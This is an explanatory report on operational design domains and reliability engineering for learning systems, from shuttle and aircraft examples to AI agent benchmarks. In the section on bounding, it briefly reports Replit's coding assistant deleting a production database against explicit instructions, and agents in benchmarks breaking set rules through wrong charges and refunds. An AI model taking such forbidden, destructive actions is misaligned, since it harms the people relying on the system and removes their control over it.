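# Bounded operational design domains for learning systems: fixed configurations, restricted use and reliability claims

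## What do an operational design domain and a reliability claim say?

An operational design domain, or ODD, is a written statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where it specifies the roads, speeds, weather and hours that a vehicle's designers planned for. Reliability engineering, an older discipline, studies how often a product will fail in use. Engineers refined its methods on hardware and then on conventional software, and now want to apply them to systems that learn their behavior from data, such as image classifiers, self-driving vehicles and language models. If nobody can show that a learning system is reliable everywhere, an operator may still be able to fix its configuration, restrict it to an ODD and make a defensible claim about how it will perform there.

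SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), better known as J3016, gives the example of a vehicle that carries passengers along a set route and works only inside a corporate campus. ISO's standard for such vehicles, *Intelligent transport systems* (2021), covers low-speed automated driving on predefined routes and includes requirements for the ODD. For example, suppose a driverless shuttle runs a two-mile loop between a parking lot and a hospital.

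The shuttle's ODD might restrict it to driving on this loop, in daylight, on dry or lightly wet roads, at no more than 15 mph, while allowing for pedestrians and cyclists nearby. Its configuration is everything about the deployed vehicle that someone could set or change, including the weights of the neural network that recognizes pedestrians, the map, the camera calibration, the braking thresholds and the onboard computer. A demand is one complete request for the system to do its job, here one trip around the loop. A failure is a trip on which the shuttle does not meet its specification. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the trips the shuttle makes in use, including, for example, the share that happen in rain or encounter a delivery van parked across the lane.

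The ODD specifies which conditions may occur, and the profile adds how often they occur. Two shuttles with the same ODD can have very different profiles if one runs mostly at noon and the other mostly at the end of the school day.

Neither of these is the same as the operational domain, which is the set of conditions the shuttle actually meets. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses a near-equivalent term, "target operational domain", for the area of deployment, and its definition allows for conditions there that lie outside the ODD. Usage varies, and FAME's *Operational domain* (2025), a glossary entry based on an ISO standard, applies the phrase to any set of operating conditions, even synthetic ones for testing. When fog settles on the hospital loop, the shuttle is still in its operational domain but has left its ODD. It then needs a fallback, which is whatever the system does at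 that point. In one of SAE's examples, a city-center vehicle with a system failure turns on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

### Where the two ideas came from

SAE International first issued J3016 in 2014. That version relied heavily on the term "driving mode", meaning a type of operation such as expressway merging or a low-speed traffic jam. The 2016 revision made ODD the preferred term for many of the same uses and defined it more broadly, so that it could cover geography, weather, traffic, speed and time of day. For example, a system might work only on a military base or only under 25 mph. An ODD belongs to a feature, not necessarily to a whole vehicle, so one car can have a traffic-jam feature with one domain and a parking feature with another.

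The idea has since spread beyond road vehicles. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a German specification extended it to AI in railways, and borrows an example from factory inspection. In that example, a model looks for defects in photographs of welds, and experts set the acceptable conditions for the photographs: a brightness requirement, rotation between −30° and +30°, and a shift of the piece by no more than 5 millimeters. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) argues that all software has an ODD by virtue of its design, even if nobody has written it down. It adds that each configuration covers only part of the system's overall ODD, which matters a good deal for learning systems. Changing the settings may also change the conditions in which the system works well.

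The operational profile has a separate origin in John Musa's work on software reliability at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) started from a problem that people who test neural networks also face. A nontrivial program has far too many possible inputs to test, and an input that works may differ by a single bit from one that fails. Instead of trying to cover all the inputs, they treated them as random draws, some more frequent than others. The profile specifies those inputs and their relative frequencies. Engineers often write it in less detail. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* describes a profile as a complete set of operations with their probabilities, where an operation is a sizable task such as processing a fax call.

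### What a reliability claim contains

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability, Lyu gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. The statement "The shuttle is 99 percent reliable" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify what counts as failure, the amount of use or the conditions. The period doesn't have to be clock time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), defines it for language models as a specified number of future tasks.

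Software does not wear out, and a design fault in a frozen, deterministic program causes the same failure every time the same triggering condition occurs. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that probability still applies because assessors do not know which inputs trigger failures or which inputs the program will receive.

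The basic measure for a system that answers discrete requests is the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. In the simplest case, with a fixed configuration that responds to each demand in the same way every time, it is

PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where the sum runs over all demands x, P(x) is the probability of that demand under the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it does not. Safety standards count only dangerous failures. Suppose the shuttle's trips come in just three kinds:

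| Trip | P(x) | What the shuttle does | Any failure | Dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear loop | 0.90 | Completes the trip | 0 | 0 |
| Van blocks the lane | 0.08 | Stops and waits for a technician | 1 | 0 |
| Low sun blinds the camera at a crossing | 0.02 | Does not yield to a pedestrian | 1 | 1 |

The PFD is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, or one dangerous failure in fifty trips on average. A real shuttle that failed this often would quickly be taken out of service. If harmless failures also count, the figure is 0.10. If the hospital adds late-afternoon runs and low-sun trips rise from 2 percent of the total to 6 percent, the PFD triples to 0.06, even though the software is unchanged.

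This weighting by frequency also makes a count of known faults a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

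A PFD applies only to the next demand, and the chance of at least one failure grows over a longer run. If trips are independent, the probability that the shuttle completes fifty trips without a dangerous failure is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 percent.

For systems that run continuously rather than on request, engineers use a failure rate per hour or per mile. In the simplest model of Musa and Ackerman, the expected number of failures after a running time t is λt, where λ is a constant rate, and the probability of no failure in that time is e^(−λt). At 0.1 failures per hour, the chance of running without a failure is about 90 percent for one hour and about 37 percent for ten. Vehicle developers use both kinds of measure, but they are not interchangeable. The shuttle's 0.02 dangerous failures per trip comes to 0.01 per mile on a two-mile loop. If the hospital adds two miles of empty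 access road to the loop, the rate per mile halves, but the danger to the pedestrian at the crossing stays the same.

Reliability also differs from safety. A shuttle that halts at every shadow is unreliable but may never hurt anyone. Another system may almost always give good service but have rare failures that are catastrophic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the two assessments need the same statistics only where every failure is catastrophic. Security differs from both because it concerns deliberate attack. A profile drawn from ordinary traffic does not show how often someone will repaint the crossing to fool the camera.

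Zhao illustrates a usable claim with a customer-support language model. A given version of the service is acceptable only if, with 95 percent confidence, the probability of a failure at or above a set severity is below 2.5 percent in one billing-dispute conversation with a customer from a stated population. The confidence level allows for the limits of finite testing. The claim needs to name the version because a language model's configuration has many parts: the weights, the system prompt, the decoding settings (which govern how the model picks each word), the documents it can retrieve, the filters and the routing of requests. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that the evidence must come from the exact configuration in deployment, and that when someone changes a prompt or a tool, engineers should retest whatever the change affects.

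### Three meanings of "stable"

People who want to freeze a learning system often say they want its behavior to be stable. "Stable" can refer to at least three properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

One is repeatability, which means that the same input produces the same output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure a version of this for AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and score the agent's consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that does not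 depend on accuracy. The shuttle that fails to detect the pedestrian whenever the sun is low is repeatable in this sense, so repeatability alone is no evidence that a system works.

Another property is a failure rate that stays constant over time. A system that flips a fair coin on every demand and fails on tails has a constant failure rate of 50 percent, but its individual outcomes are not repeatable. In the late-afternoon timetable example, the shuttle's behavior was perfectly repeatable, but its failure rate tripled because its use had changed. Most reliability statistics depend on a constant failure rate. Musa and Ackerman's constant λ describes unchanging software under an unchanging operational profile, and their example is the firmware in a computer terminal.

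In the last sense, which comes from control engineering, stability means that a physical process stays within bounds. Two such processes in SAE International's account of driving are keeping the vehicle properly placed in its lane and keeping an appropriate gap to the vehicle ahead. A shuttle can do both precisely and still miss a stop where passengers are waiting. A steering controller that overcorrects may make the vehicle weave more and more widely in the same way on every run, so that its behavior is repeatable but unbounded. Evidence for one kind of stability is not evidence for another, so a claim that a system is "stable" needs to specify the kind.

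### The hypothesis

Musa and Ackerman's two conditions are that the software and its use stay unchanged. A developer of a learning system might therefore try freezing the configuration and restricting the use, hoping to reduce the combinations of configuration, input and operating condition that can still occur once controls are in place. These combinations can be called the effective parameter space. A frozen network contributes only one configuration to this space, however many weights it has.

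A toy example from Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach* has three types of road (motorway, regional, rural) and two times of day, which make six combinations. If the operator might run any of four software versions, there are twenty-four. Freezing the version brings the number back to six, and allowing only regional roads by day brings it to one. That one combination still contains an endless variety of camera images, so the count is only a rough guide. The effect on the PFD depends on how much probability of failure the excluded combinations contributed, so excluding conditions that never arose doesn't improve it.

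The hypothesis is that freezing a system's configuration and restricting its use together reduce the range of cases enough for the standard tools of reliability engineering to apply to those that remain. Rabanser and colleagues point out that these tools presuppose a well-defined failure, a known operational profile and bounded operating conditions. An enforced operational design domain bounds the conditions. It may also make the operational profile easier to estimate, but it does not establish how often each condition occurs or define what counts as a failure.

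If the shuttle's operator bans trips in low sun and the ban holds, the PFD for dangerous failures drops from 0.02 to zero. Harmless failures rise from 8 percent of trips to about 8.2 percent, because blocked-lane trips make up a slightly larger share of the remaining trips. The example includes a table of which trips fail, but the developer of a real learning system has no such table. The developer has to find out from testing both where the failures lie and whether the restrictions keep the system away from them.

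## Why do standard reliability methods break down on unrestricted AI systems?

Engineers who build conventional machines also don't know in advance which demands a machine will fail to meet. They have several methods to make up for this, but each works only if the machine and its use meet certain conditions.

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out what each failure would do to the whole. A fault tree works in the opposite direction. It starts from one unwanted event, such as the hospital shuttle hitting a pedestrian, and goes back through AND and OR gates to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its engineers estimated the chance of a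 catastrophic reactor failure by assigning probabilities to the smaller events and combining them.

Many such probabilities come from a measured failure rate. If a type of relay has a constant failure rate and a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours, a plant with a thousand of them can expect a failure every ten hours. Reliability growth models apply to a product that engineers are still debugging. They run it until it fails, fix the cause and run it again, and the model extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures. For systems with backups, redundancy calculations multiply the failure probabilities of the parallel parts.

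| Tool | What it gives | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of failure modes, with their effects | Engineers can name the failure modes in advance and tie them to parts |
| Fault tree | The probability of one unwanted event | Engineers know which smaller failures lead to the event and how those failures depend on one another |
| Constant failure rate | The expected number of failures in a given amount of use | The item and its mix of demands stay the same, and someone notices each failure |
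| Reliability growth model | Current reliability and a forecast | Fixes work and add no new faults, and test demands resemble real ones |
| Redundancy calculation | The probability that all the backups fail together | The backups fail independently |

An AI agent that may take on any task and open any web page can violate all of these conditions at once.

### Where the assumptions fail

Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify and bound how a system fails, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system in an open environment. Even a fairly narrow system can fail because of how its parts interact. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong. No single part appears to have failed, so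 an FMEA that examined each part separately could miss the problem.

A failure rate also has to describe a fixed item. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found that versions of the ChatGPT service assessed only months apart behaved substantially differently. A failure rate averaged over those versions may not be accurate for any of them.

Reliability growth models do allow the item to change, but *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observes that most of them treat every fix as perfect or average out the setbacks. This is risky even in ordinary software, because a bad fix can do unlimited harm. In a learning system the fix may be retraining, which can change the response to inputs unrelated to the original failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the cautious course as treating the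 program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free running since then.

Debugging brings diminishing returns even when the fixes work. In Littlewood's example of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th. This was less than a fourfold increase, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

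The mix of demands matters as much for a language model as for the shuttle. In an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that Zhao summarizes, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension tasks and 55.2 percent on another. By a simple weighted average, its failure rate is 12.7 percent if nine tasks in ten come from the easier set and 41.2 percent if nine in ten come from the harder set. Nobody knows which mix of tasks an assistant open to everyone will receive next month.

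An operator who uses one AI system to check another cannot assume that the two fail independently. Suppose two language-model agents review the same work and each misses one error in 100. Both will miss the same error only once in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but once in 100 if they run on the same model and miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that shared a model tended strongly to fail together, and they advise against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. Littlewood and Strigini note a similar problem in conventional engineering, where simple redundancy calculations for hardware ignore the design faults that identical backups share.

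Finally, standard reliability methods depend on someone noticing failures. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that bereavement discounts could be claimed after travel. Rabanser and colleagues recount that the chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty, and that the customer bought a full-fare ticket and learned of the error only when the airline refused a refund. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were right more often than others but also produced more plausible wrong answers, some of which human participants overlooked.

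Reported AI failures are hard to convert into a failure rate. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) found 72 reliability-related cases among 126 in a public database of AI incidents, and 29 of the 72 involved deaths or injuries. Engineers can use such cases to identify failure modes, but to calculate a failure rate they would also need to know how much people used the systems. The database draws mainly on news stories, which rarely report usage.

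### Random and systematic failure

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the more basic objection that engineers should not apply hardware techniques such as FMEA and fault trees to AI systems. Hardware parts fail at random, for example when radiation causes a component to malfunction, and engineers can measure how often this happens. Software fails systematically, because of problems in its design. If two threads wrongly access the same variable at the same time, the only fix is to change the design. Khlaaf argues that treating software failures as random would be technically infeasible and would not help anyone find the design problems.

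Machine learning makes reliability harder to assure because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Good design practice therefore gives less assurance than it does in ordinary software. Khlaaf recommends methods for identifying hazards across the whole system, within an operational design domain adapted to AI.

Software engineers had a similar argument decades earlier. Littlewood argues that "systematic" describes only how a fault produces a failure. The fault still has a probability of causing a failure, because it is uncertain when the next triggering input will arrive. Littlewood therefore holds that the same measures of reliability suit both systematic and random failures, although the models behind them usually differ.

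Adams's IBM data, the source of the 5,000-year faults mentioned earlier, show how widely the rates of systematic faults can vary. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time a fault would take to cause a failure. In the class that caused failures most often, this time was 19 months, but that class never held more than 1.1 percent of a product's faults.

Multiplying each class's share of the faults by its failure rate gives its relative contribution to failures. For the first product in Littlewood's table, the 19-month faults made up only 0.7 percent of the total but would account for about 42 percent of failures, while the 5,000-year faults made up a third of the total and would account for less than 1 percent. The supplier would still see failures from a 5,000-year fault more often than any one customer, since 5,000 installations with the same fault would together produce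 about one failure a year.

Littlewood's reply defeats the idea that systematic failures cannot have probabilities. Khlaaf's own framework requires such probabilities, because it rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. One of its examples puts the likelihood that a language model's biased output disproportionately harms some groups between one in 1,000 and one in 10, though Khlaaf leaves open how to determine such figures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, but it also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

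The rest of Khlaaf's objection still holds. Engineers cannot learn from a failure rate which flaw to fix, and no table of component failure rates covers a newly trained neural network. Littlewood's argument also requires at least rough knowledge of the mix of demands, because the probability comes from that mix. Littlewood warned in 2000 that nobody could yet test a program in one environment and use reliability models to predict its failures in another.

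### Agents in open environments

Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents do not meet the conditions that standard reliability methods require. An agent can meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so it has no fixed distribution of demands. Its operating conditions are also unspecified, and they drift as the surrounding software, data and users change. Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose twelve metrics in four groups instead of estimating a probability of failure-free operation. The metrics are a working substitute until the field can properly define demands, operating conditions and failure.

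Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files. They also worked on 26 of the 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark; the researchers excluded the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the setting that controls random variation at zero wherever users could adjust it. In further tests, the researchers reworded every task five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

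| Group | What the metrics measure | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Outcome consistency was low for all models; agents chose similar actions but varied the order |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models coped with faults and format changes; some were much more sensitive to rewording than others |
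| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matched the average success rate better in recent models; on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break set rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

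Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, which averages the first three groups of metrics, improved only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average so that a good score could not hide a rare catastrophe. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. None of the twelve metrics gives the probability of failure in a particular deployment, because the benchmark tasks are not a sample of the tasks in any deployment.

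The difference between the two benchmarks is relevant to the case for bounding because τ-bench is a closed simulation with structured tools, while on GAIA agents use the open internet. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, and overall reliability improved moderately there but barely changed on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structure makes consistent behavior easier, but add that task difficulty or their evaluation setup may also have contributed. Even in the closed setting, all the agents were severely overconfident, and most agents' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying their failures.

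Consistency also affects how much an operator can gain from restricting an agent to certain tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60 percent of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, so its outcome consistency score is 1. If the operator can recognize those 40 tasks in advance and exclude them, the failure rate on the rest is zero. The other agent has a 60 percent chance of success on every task, so its score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and excluding tasks would not make it more reliable.

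### Keeping the concepts and changing the models

Pan et al. and Zhao accept much of this diagnosis but think engineers can use the classical concepts now. They disagree with Rabanser et al. mostly about timing, since Rabanser et al. also want formal definitions of failure, demand and operating conditions for agents eventually.

Pan and colleagues describe a reliability claim as having three parts: a definition of failure, a specification of the operating envelope (the intended users, inputs, tools and hostile conditions) and documented evidence. The evidence supports the claim only while the operating envelope stays materially the same.

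In this scheme, failure depends on how the system reached its result as well as on the result itself. A correct answer reached through invalid reasoning is a failure, and so is an unauthorized action. An agent succeeds if it recognizes that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the case to a person. An operator who adopts this scoring will need to limit handovers, since an agent that passed every task to a person would never fail.

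The adapted FMEA covers four levels, from lowest to highest: technical components, such as the model and its search tool; the agent's loop of observing, planning and acting; its compliance with rules and permissions; and the network of agents and people around it. For each failure mode, engineers record the likely causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions, and one signal is an attempt to delete something. The controls include an independent gate that every action must pass and a way to reverse what the agent has done.

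This improves on examining each part separately, and the analysis can now include mistakes like the maintenance assistant's. But it does not make the list complete, because engineers can only enter failure modes they have thought of.

Other reliability tools need similar translation. An accelerated test puts a product under extra stress to bring out failures sooner. For an AI system, that stress might be reworded queries or corrupted memory. A repair might be retraining or a stricter permission gate, and engineers might measure use in miles, task-hours or tool calls. They would still need to check whether the resulting models fit field data.

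Zhao reaches a similar position by comparing five cases: a coin toss, safety software, image classifiers, autonomous vehicles and a language-model service. Anyone can see how a coin landed, and one toss does not affect the next. In a language-model service, another fallible model may judge each answer, and earlier turns in a conversation affect later ones.

A single request can also take many forms. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who varied only the format of prompts to LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points. An operational profile that lists "billing question" as one demand therefore omits how often customers use each form of the question. Zhao thinks these complications call for more careful models but don't change what reliability means. Zhao proposes a research program for building such models, but nobody has yet validated it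 as a whole.

Zhao is right that the formula for the probability of failure on demand, Σ P(x) · F(x), makes as much sense for an unrestricted agent as for a shuttle. But nobody can supply P, the frequencies of the demands, and F may change with the next software update. Zhao, like Pan and colleagues, gets around this by limiting each claim to a stated version, set of users and set of conditions, so their reply already relies on some form of bounding.

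### Which violations bounding could repair

An operator can remove the violations that come from openness. Freezing the configuration keeps the item fixed, as long as the supplier does not change it. Limiting a service to billing disputes makes its demands similar enough that past records can show roughly how often each kind occurs. Taking away a tool rules out the failures that require it. For example, Rabanser and colleagues report that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade this. It could not have done so without permission to delete.

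Restricting a system to a bounded domain still leaves some assumptions of standard reliability methods violated. Two copies of a frozen model still fail on the same inputs, and fixing one fault can introduce another. A wrong answer about a bill can look as plausible as a wrong answer about anything else, although a narrower service makes it easier to write down the right answers and check the system's outputs against them.

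The hardest violation to repair is a failure mode within the domain that nobody has thought of. Suppose the shuttle's network does not recognize a patient pushing an IV stand. The patient crosses in daylight, on a dry road, at the usual crossing, so every condition in the ODD holds. If this happens on one trip in 10,000, a test of 1,000 representative trips has about a 90 percent chance of never including it. The failure will not appear in an FMEA either, unless somebody suggests it. A bounded domain helps a little, because engineers who know the shuttle will serve a hospital can watch who crosses the road there.

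## How is an operational design domain specified for an AI component?

So far, the hospital shuttle's ODD has been a single sentence that uses terms such as "daylight" and "lightly wet" roads. Two inspectors could disagree about whether it allows the shuttle to set out at dusk in a drizzle. Engineers can settle such questions in advance in four steps.

Engineers begin by choosing attributes, such as light, rain and speed, and then set the permitted values of each one. Next, they forbid combinations of values that are unacceptable together, even though each value is acceptable alone. A shuttle might cope with a wet road or a fairly low sun, but not with both at once, when the sun glares off the road. The engineers then link each attribute to something that a person or an instrument can measure. "Daylight" might become at least 1,000 lux at the roadside, and "lightly wet" might become less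 than 2 millimeters of rain in the past hour. If nobody can measure an attribute, the engineers have to choose another.

### Standard lists of attributes

Engineers can take the attributes for a road vehicle from an existing list, which Khastgir (2020) set out in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* and BSI published as PAS 1883. Its three main groups are scenery (fixed features such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (the weather and the atmosphere) and dynamic elements (everything that moves, including the automated vehicle itself). Each group branches into finer attributes. Scenery, for example, includes the drivable area and its geometry, down to the radius of each curve. The units include lux for light, millimeters per hour for rain and oktas for cloud cover.

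PAS 1883 allows limits to depend on one another. In one of its examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 40 mph in rain and 70 mph otherwise. Under PAS 1883, an entry that names no types includes all of them, so if the shuttle's ODD permits just "junctions", the shuttle has to handle every type of junction in the taxonomy.

ISO (2023) followed with an international standard, ISO 34503. It uses the same three groups (Connected Automated Driving, *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles*, 2023) and adds requirements for the format of the definition. The standard applies mainly to vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only under certain conditions, because a level 5 vehicle has an unlimited ODD. Neither standard covers test procedures or sets requirements for monitoring the attributes.

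Both standards are written for people to read. ASAM (2025), an association that standardizes tools for automotive development, released OpenODD 1.0.0 so that software could read an ODD too. OpenODD provides a data model and rules that include or exclude conditions. Engineers can write the rules in a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) or in a language that ASAM already uses for test scenarios, and can translate one format into another. An earlier ASAM draft describes what users wanted from such a format. For example, a test engineer wanted to know whether a scenario lies inside the ODD, and a data scientist wanted to compare two versions of an ODD to find which scenarios had been added or removed.

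### From a list of attributes to a domain

The hospital shuttle and a highway truck could both use PAS 1883's list, although their ODDs would have almost nothing in common. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, makes the difference precise. Each attribute has a set of possible values, D₁, D₂ and so on, and together they span a space of combinations:

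OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Shakeri calls this space the operational domain, which is a wider use of the term than the conditions a system actually meets. A specification is a set of statements about the attributes, joined by "and" and "not". The ODD is the part of the space where the specification holds:

ODD = {x in OD : Spec(x) is true}

The taxonomy supplies only the space, and somebody must add the statements to create an ODD. Shakeri therefore argues that ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 are misnamed, because they classify the operational domain rather than the ODD.

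Writing the statements formally can expose ambiguities. Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle that operates on motorways without pedestrians, at speeds "up to" 60 km/h. The formal version requires a speed below 60, so it excludes a vehicle traveling at exactly 60, which the original sentence allows. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but PAS 1883's rain rule can already be written using "and" and "not", as not (rain and speed above 40 mph).

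A specification also needs a rule for attributes it omits. What Shakeri calls the permissive assumption allows every value of an omitted attribute, so a shuttle whose ODD does not mention smoke may drive through thick smoke. The opposite rule forbids whatever the specification does not list. This is safer, but it might keep the shuttle parked when there are fallen leaves on the road if the specification does not list them. Engineers can choose either rule, as long as they record which one.

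Shakeri also sets aside measurement error, which matters at the boundary of the domain. If a light meter can read up to 10 percent too high, an operator who wants at least 1,000 lux must require a reading of at least 1,100 lux.

### From the vehicle to the component

"Daylight" and "dry road" describe the world, but the shuttle's pedestrian detector receives only pixels. Its own ODD has to be about images.

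Some of the translation is simple geometry. Suppose the shuttle needs one second to react and then brakes at 3 meters per second squared. At 15 mph it travels about 14 meters before it stops, so it must detect a pedestrian at least that far away. With a typical camera (a focal length of 1,000 pixels), a child one meter tall appears about 70 pixels high at that distance. If the hospital raises the speed limit in the vehicle's ODD to 25 mph, the stopping distance grows to 32 meters, and the detector must be able to recognize the same child at a height of about 31 pixels.

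| Condition for the shuttle | Possible conditions for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Daylight | Average image brightness within set limits; few overexposed pixels |
| Dry or lightly wet road | A minimum contrast between person and background; limited blur from drops on the lens |
| At most 15 mph | A person at least 70 pixels high; limited motion blur |

The two domains do not match exactly. A doctor in a white coat who walks past a white wall at noon may have too little contrast for the detector, even though every condition in the shuttle's ODD holds. Engineers who check only the vehicle-level conditions would miss this case.

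In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start with the operating conditions for the whole aircraft. They allocate these first to a subsystem, then to a "machine-learning constituent" (the model together with the processing before and after it), and finally to the model itself. At each level, engineers consider the environment, the aircraft's own state, such as altitude and speed, and the health of the system, such as whether a sensor has failed. For an optical sensor, the environment includes brightness, contrast and blur.

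One example is a constituent that operates during takeoff. Its operational design domain (ODD) runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The constituent must then handle takeoffs below sea level without the model. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so the developers must either exclude them from the ODD or raise its speed limit, for instance to Mach 0.5.

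Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data that a model may receive. An outlier lies outside the ODD. An edge case has one parameter at its limit. An "inlier" is bad data that falls inside the ODD by mistake, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet that a scaling error turns into 2,000. "Novelty" data look acceptable only because the ODD lacks a parameter. For example, an ODD may list only altitude and Mach number, leaving out temperature. Mach number is speed relative to the speed of sound, which is higher in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model can then receive ordinary-looking values for both parameters and respond as if the day were cool.

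### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts can usually give a range for each parameter, but they find it much harder to say which values occur together. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the domain from records of past operation.

Each record is a point whose coordinates are the parameter values at one moment. After merging duplicates and setting some records aside for calibration, the algorithm centers a smooth bump on each remaining point xᵢ:

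αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

The bump has height 1 at the recorded point and falls toward 0 with distance. Its squared width vᵢₖ in dimension k depends on d, the gap in that dimension to the nearest other point. Apart from a tiny minimum, it is

vᵢₖ = m² · ln N · e^(−d/m)

where N is the number of points and m is the median distance between nearest neighbors. Points in crowded areas get wide bumps that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. The algorithm then combines the bumps into one score:

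α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

For example, two overlapping bumps of height 0.5 give a score of 0.75. If engineers have labeled some conditions as outside the domain, the algorithm checks the score at each of them. Wherever the score is too high, the algorithm narrows the bump that contributes most and checks again.

Finally, the algorithm uses the records it set aside to choose a threshold. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches that threshold. With a "false-exclusion budget" of 10 percent, at most about one in ten future records of the same kind will fall below it.

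Christensen and colleagues tried this on two preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal maneuvers. They had 622,110 recorded points for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Because they knew the true domains, they could check each result against a million test points.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all test points that truly lay inside the domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
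| Share of accepted points that truly lay inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Share of true domain points accepted, at a 10% budget | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method almost never accepted a condition it should have rejected, but it left out much of the real domain. This is consistent with the 10 percent budget because the budget applies to conditions like those in the records, while the test points also covered large areas outside the records.

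The method did much better than drawing the smallest convex shape around the data, which also encloses any holes. In a separate test, the researchers removed one region from the vertical system's domain. The convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of held-out points from that region, while the new method accepted 4.2 percent, or 0.55 percent when it was given labeled examples of the region to exclude.

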